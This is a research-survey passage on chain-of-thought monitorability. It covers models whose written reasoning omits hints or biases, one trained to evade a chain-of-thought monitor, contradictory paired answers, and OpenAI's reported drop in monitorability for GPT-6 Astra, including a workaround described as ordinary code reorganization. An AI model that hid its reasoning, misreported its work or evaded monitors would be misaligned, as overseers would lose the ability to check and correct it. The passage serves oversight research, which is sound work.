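A chain of thought can carry all the information about an output and still mislead its reader. If a model writes "I will solve this properly" before every cheat and "I will take a shortcut" before every honest solution, a reader who knows the statements are reversed can predict its behavior perfectly, but one who takes them at face value will be wrong every time. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues more generally that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information.

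The penalty on private codes discourages such a change, but it can't correct a chain of reasoning that was misleading from the start. The reward also doesn't favor true reasons over invented ones. An argument that leaves out a professor's hint gets the same reward as an admission of having followed it, as long as both make the hinted answer equally likely.

### What the reward accepts

Each of these methods trains a model to produce whatever scores well on its measure, which is the agreed label in one case, the matching word in another and the predictive text in a third. The measure may track the truth closely at first and less closely once a model has trained against it. The clearest example is the cheating model, which Anwar and colleagues trained to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its chains of thought. Their own method gives the model no feedback from a monitor,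 so it has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

A developer would therefore need to check the result with a measure not used in training. For example, if training rewarded the model for mentioning planted opinions, the developer could test whether readers can now predict its answers to altered questions. Li and colleagues likewise advise that, when the stakes are high, people should always validate a model's descriptions of itself with experiments or tools that examine its internals.

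The cautious alternative is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reinforcement learning as teaching a reasoning model that its chain is a private space where it can think anything without being punished. The model then has no direct incentive to make the text look good, and training favors whatever thinking leads to high-scoring answers. As the hint tests showed, leaving the chain out of the reward isn't enough to make a model mention its shortcuts.

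*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's chain of thought can become misleading even when the grader sees only the output. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also learn to make its reasoning look safe. And because each word depends on the words before it, a safe-looking chain makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the chain that led to it.

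## Observations of ordinary use and of released models

Training can unintentionally change what a chain of thought reveals, so researchers also need to study what released models write in response to ordinary prompts. Without a planted hint, they don't know in advance what a model might be leaving out. To look for omissions, they can ask questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, or change one detail in thousands of realistic cases and check whether the model's decisions change.

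### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The right answer is yes to one and no to the other, so a model that answers no to both must be wrong once. The prompts contained no hints, but the researchers generated them from a database rather than collecting them from real users.

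One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no. Its reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked in a separate conversation whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no. This time its reasoning was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations would have little reason to suspect that the model applies a different standard when the question is reversed.

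A model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes contradict itself by chance. The main experiment used 4,834 pairs, with 10 responses to each question, and the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer.
- Across all questions of that kind, such as those asking which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
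- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

If a model chose every answer by coin toss, about 4% of pairs would meet the first condition. The second condition removes nearly all of these, because a group of 100 pairs has 2,000 responses, and that many coin tosses would hardly ever split 55 to 45. If a model did lean one way, chance could still make an uncertain pair qualify. The researchers therefore collected 100 responses to each question from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

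| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | 3.25% | 157 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% | 2 |

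The three reasoning models at the bottom did best, but their exact rates are unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions and estimate that about 2% ambiguity remains. That would be nearly 100 pairs, more than they flagged as unfaithful for any of the last five models. An ambiguous pair doesn't automatically count as unfaithful, but better filtering had already lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%. The question about the river and the salt flat is a little odd, so they also tested six models on 2,650 pairs of places that were nearly in line with each other. The main findings held.

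Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased how often it contradicted itself. With the smaller limit, it declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger one. A model can't contradict itself on a question it declines to answer, so part of its near-perfect score with the smaller limit came from these refusals.

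Reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, so its two answers could contradict each other even if it explained each one faithfully. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model cited different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, without changing its line of argument. Differences in recall could explain at least some of these contradictions, but not those in the roughly 18% of pairs where the model used the same facts in a different argument. Using probes, the researchers also found that the model's leaning towards yes or no was partly present in its activations before the reasoning began. They treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

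They then looked for false claims in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was right, but the text contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid.

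An illogical step may still be faithful, because the model may really have jumped to its conclusion. The model's claim that it examined the matter carefully is harder to defend, unless it did some checking within its layers. Reasoning models from all three developers took fewer of these shortcuts than the same developers' ordinary models.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

Loan decisions don't have an agreed right answer, so a contradiction is harder to spot. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear among its reasons. It works as follows:

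1. A language model reads 30 cases, without the tested model's answers, and suggests attributes that might matter, such as an applicant's religion.
2. For each attribute, a language model rewrites many cases in two versions that are meant to differ only in that attribute.
3. The tested model writes its reasoning and a decision for both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differ, a language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a justification. If it does so in more than 30% of these cases, the search drops the attribute.
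5. A statistical test determines whether the changed decisions favor one version more than chance would allow, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of attributes tested.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

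Round numbers close to what these figures imply show how the test works. Suppose that 220 applicants get a loan only in the minority version and 130 only in the majority version:

effect = (220 − 130) ÷ 2,500 = 3.6 percentage points

If religion made no difference, about half of the 350 changed decisions should have gone each way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. But the model answered each version only once, and the 130 decisions that went the other way suggest that many changes were random. If random changes are equally common in both directions, religion accounts for only about 90 of the 350. As with the stockings, the evidence shows an effect on the group but not which applicants were affected.

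This also makes the 12.4% hard to interpret. It is about 43 of the 350 changed decisions. If all 43 were among the 90 that religion caused, the model would have cited religion in nearly half of the cases where it changed the decision. The model does omit religion from its explanations, but the rate could be much lower than the headline figure suggests.

The search covered seven models and three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and deciding on 1,500 synthetic university applications. Reported effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the table gives some examples.

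| Task | Model | Attribute it favored | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Ability to speak Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 |
| Loans | GPT-4.1 | Female applicant | 1.5 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 |

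The job descriptions didn't ask for Spanish, and the researchers had not suggested it as something to search for. Even the largest effect changes the overall outcome for only about 60 applicants in 1,000, so nobody could detect it by reading one explanation.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favor certain attributes, either openly or in secret. It found 34 of 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But on the real tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of the reported effects included zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real. Rewriting a case can also change more than the intended attribute. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic influence, including some that a bank might reasonably care about.

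If a model writes that ethnicity is irrelevant, the search counts this as a mention and drops the attribute, even if ethnicity did affect the decision. This matters most for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which often brought up demographic details and sometimes dismissed them. It mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's responses disclose more, but falsely denying that an attribute mattered would mislead a reader more than not mentioning it.

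### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Most of the models in these studies are now at least a year old. For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran before release. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well an observer can identify particular aspects of what a model did, which is easier to test than faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes and that developers should measure monitorability instead. A chain of thought could leave out much of the computation and still let a monitor tell whether the model had cheated.

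OpenAI's tests give a second model, the monitor, a question about the first model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, which theorem it used in a proof, or whether its code has a certain property. The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor and that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and outputs.

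OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability had fallen since its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence; some chains were empty.

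Monitors' average score can fall simply because a model writes short chains more often. Suppose monitors score 0.5 on short chains and 0.8 on long ones for both of two models. If the older model writes short chains 20% of the time and the newer one 70% of the time, their averages are 0.74 and 0.59, even though their chains of the same length are equally informative. Much of Astra's decline follows this pattern, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

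Some of the decline remained. In a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains gave what looked like an independent reason, the same kind of omission as in the hint tests. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone reading only the final answers would have been better informed than before. In some coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

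Astra can also do more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave it competition mathematics problems without letting it write any steps. The estimated time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The estimate for Astra may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training. The ability is uneven. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, notes that without written steps Astra does poorly on chess puzzles and sudoku, which people can solve fairly quickly.

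These two changes are consistent with each other, and OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. AISI found that people could generally still follow Astra's written reasoning, but that it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

### Repeated passes through the same layers

Some commentators suspected that Astra's design had changed to use recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth sends the activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. For example, if a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token goes through 100 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 60. The extra passes produce no text, so in the cup problem a model could use them to combine more swaps before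 writing anything, and fewer of the ball's positions would appear in its text.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra, and that safety experts feared it would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a software company's guide, quotes him as writing that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement limits how deep Astra can be but doesn't show how much of that depth, if any, comes from repeated layers.

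The effect of doubling a model's depth depends on the problem. If each step needs the result of the one before, twice the depth allows about twice as many steps. If the model can combine steps in pairs, as in the cup problem, 6 rounds are enough for 64 swaps and 12 rounds for 4,096. In practice, other limits would probably stop a model long before it reached 4,096 swaps.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that this design doesn't carry a hidden state of unlimited depth through the whole text, as older recurrent networks do. Each token gets a limited number of passes, and more passes presumably stop helping after some point. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers does not itself suppress written reasoning. A model that computes more per token may need fewer written steps, but a larger ordinary model may too.

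However, a limit on each token might not limit the whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped models in which an early pass on one token can use what a late pass stored for the previous token. Hidden steps could then build on one another from token to token, even if the words were filler. This objection applies only if Astra stores and shares results this way.

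### Possible causes of the decline

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than earlier models, meaning that it better follows instructions about how to write the chain, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause this greater control. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a trivia question in its chain. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so the written text can't have contained the basis for its answer.

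This statement about architecture doesn't cover the shorter chains or the ability to solve problems without written steps. OpenAI found that control increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with that ability, but the correlation doesn't show what caused either. If Astra's layers do more computation per token, the architecture could have contributed to the ability, and perhaps indirectly to the control and the shorter chains.

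A later OpenAI study apparently gives architecture a larger role. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers examined how training changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the models could increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. They linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and pressure to save computation, as well as to greater ability. This need not contradict the system card, since the card's denial concerned only control over the chain. A press account is weaker evidence than the study itself, particularly on how the researchers separated causes that had changed together.

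Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

The researchers also treat these measurements as proxies. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to, but in some of the later study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors.

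Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and now at OpenAI, wrote that the company was still investigating why monitorability was falling. The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" by the trend.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's report is good evidence that Astra's chains reveal less than Sol's on these tests, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating a decline in its own safety measurements. The size of the decline is less certain, because OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both models, and Sol may find its own style of reasoning easier to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside critique, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company plays down the decline.

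Reassuring statements need more checking. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought. But it had previously disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of several released models during training, despite its policy against doing so. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The review assessed OpenAI's arguments but did not repeat the experiments.

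Outside testers had limited access to Astra. AISI had little time and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days and could read Astra's chains on two of them. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chains.

Other researchers can now run many of OpenAI's tests, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But they still need access to a model's chain of thought to score it. AISI expected to rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning for some of its monitoring, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.
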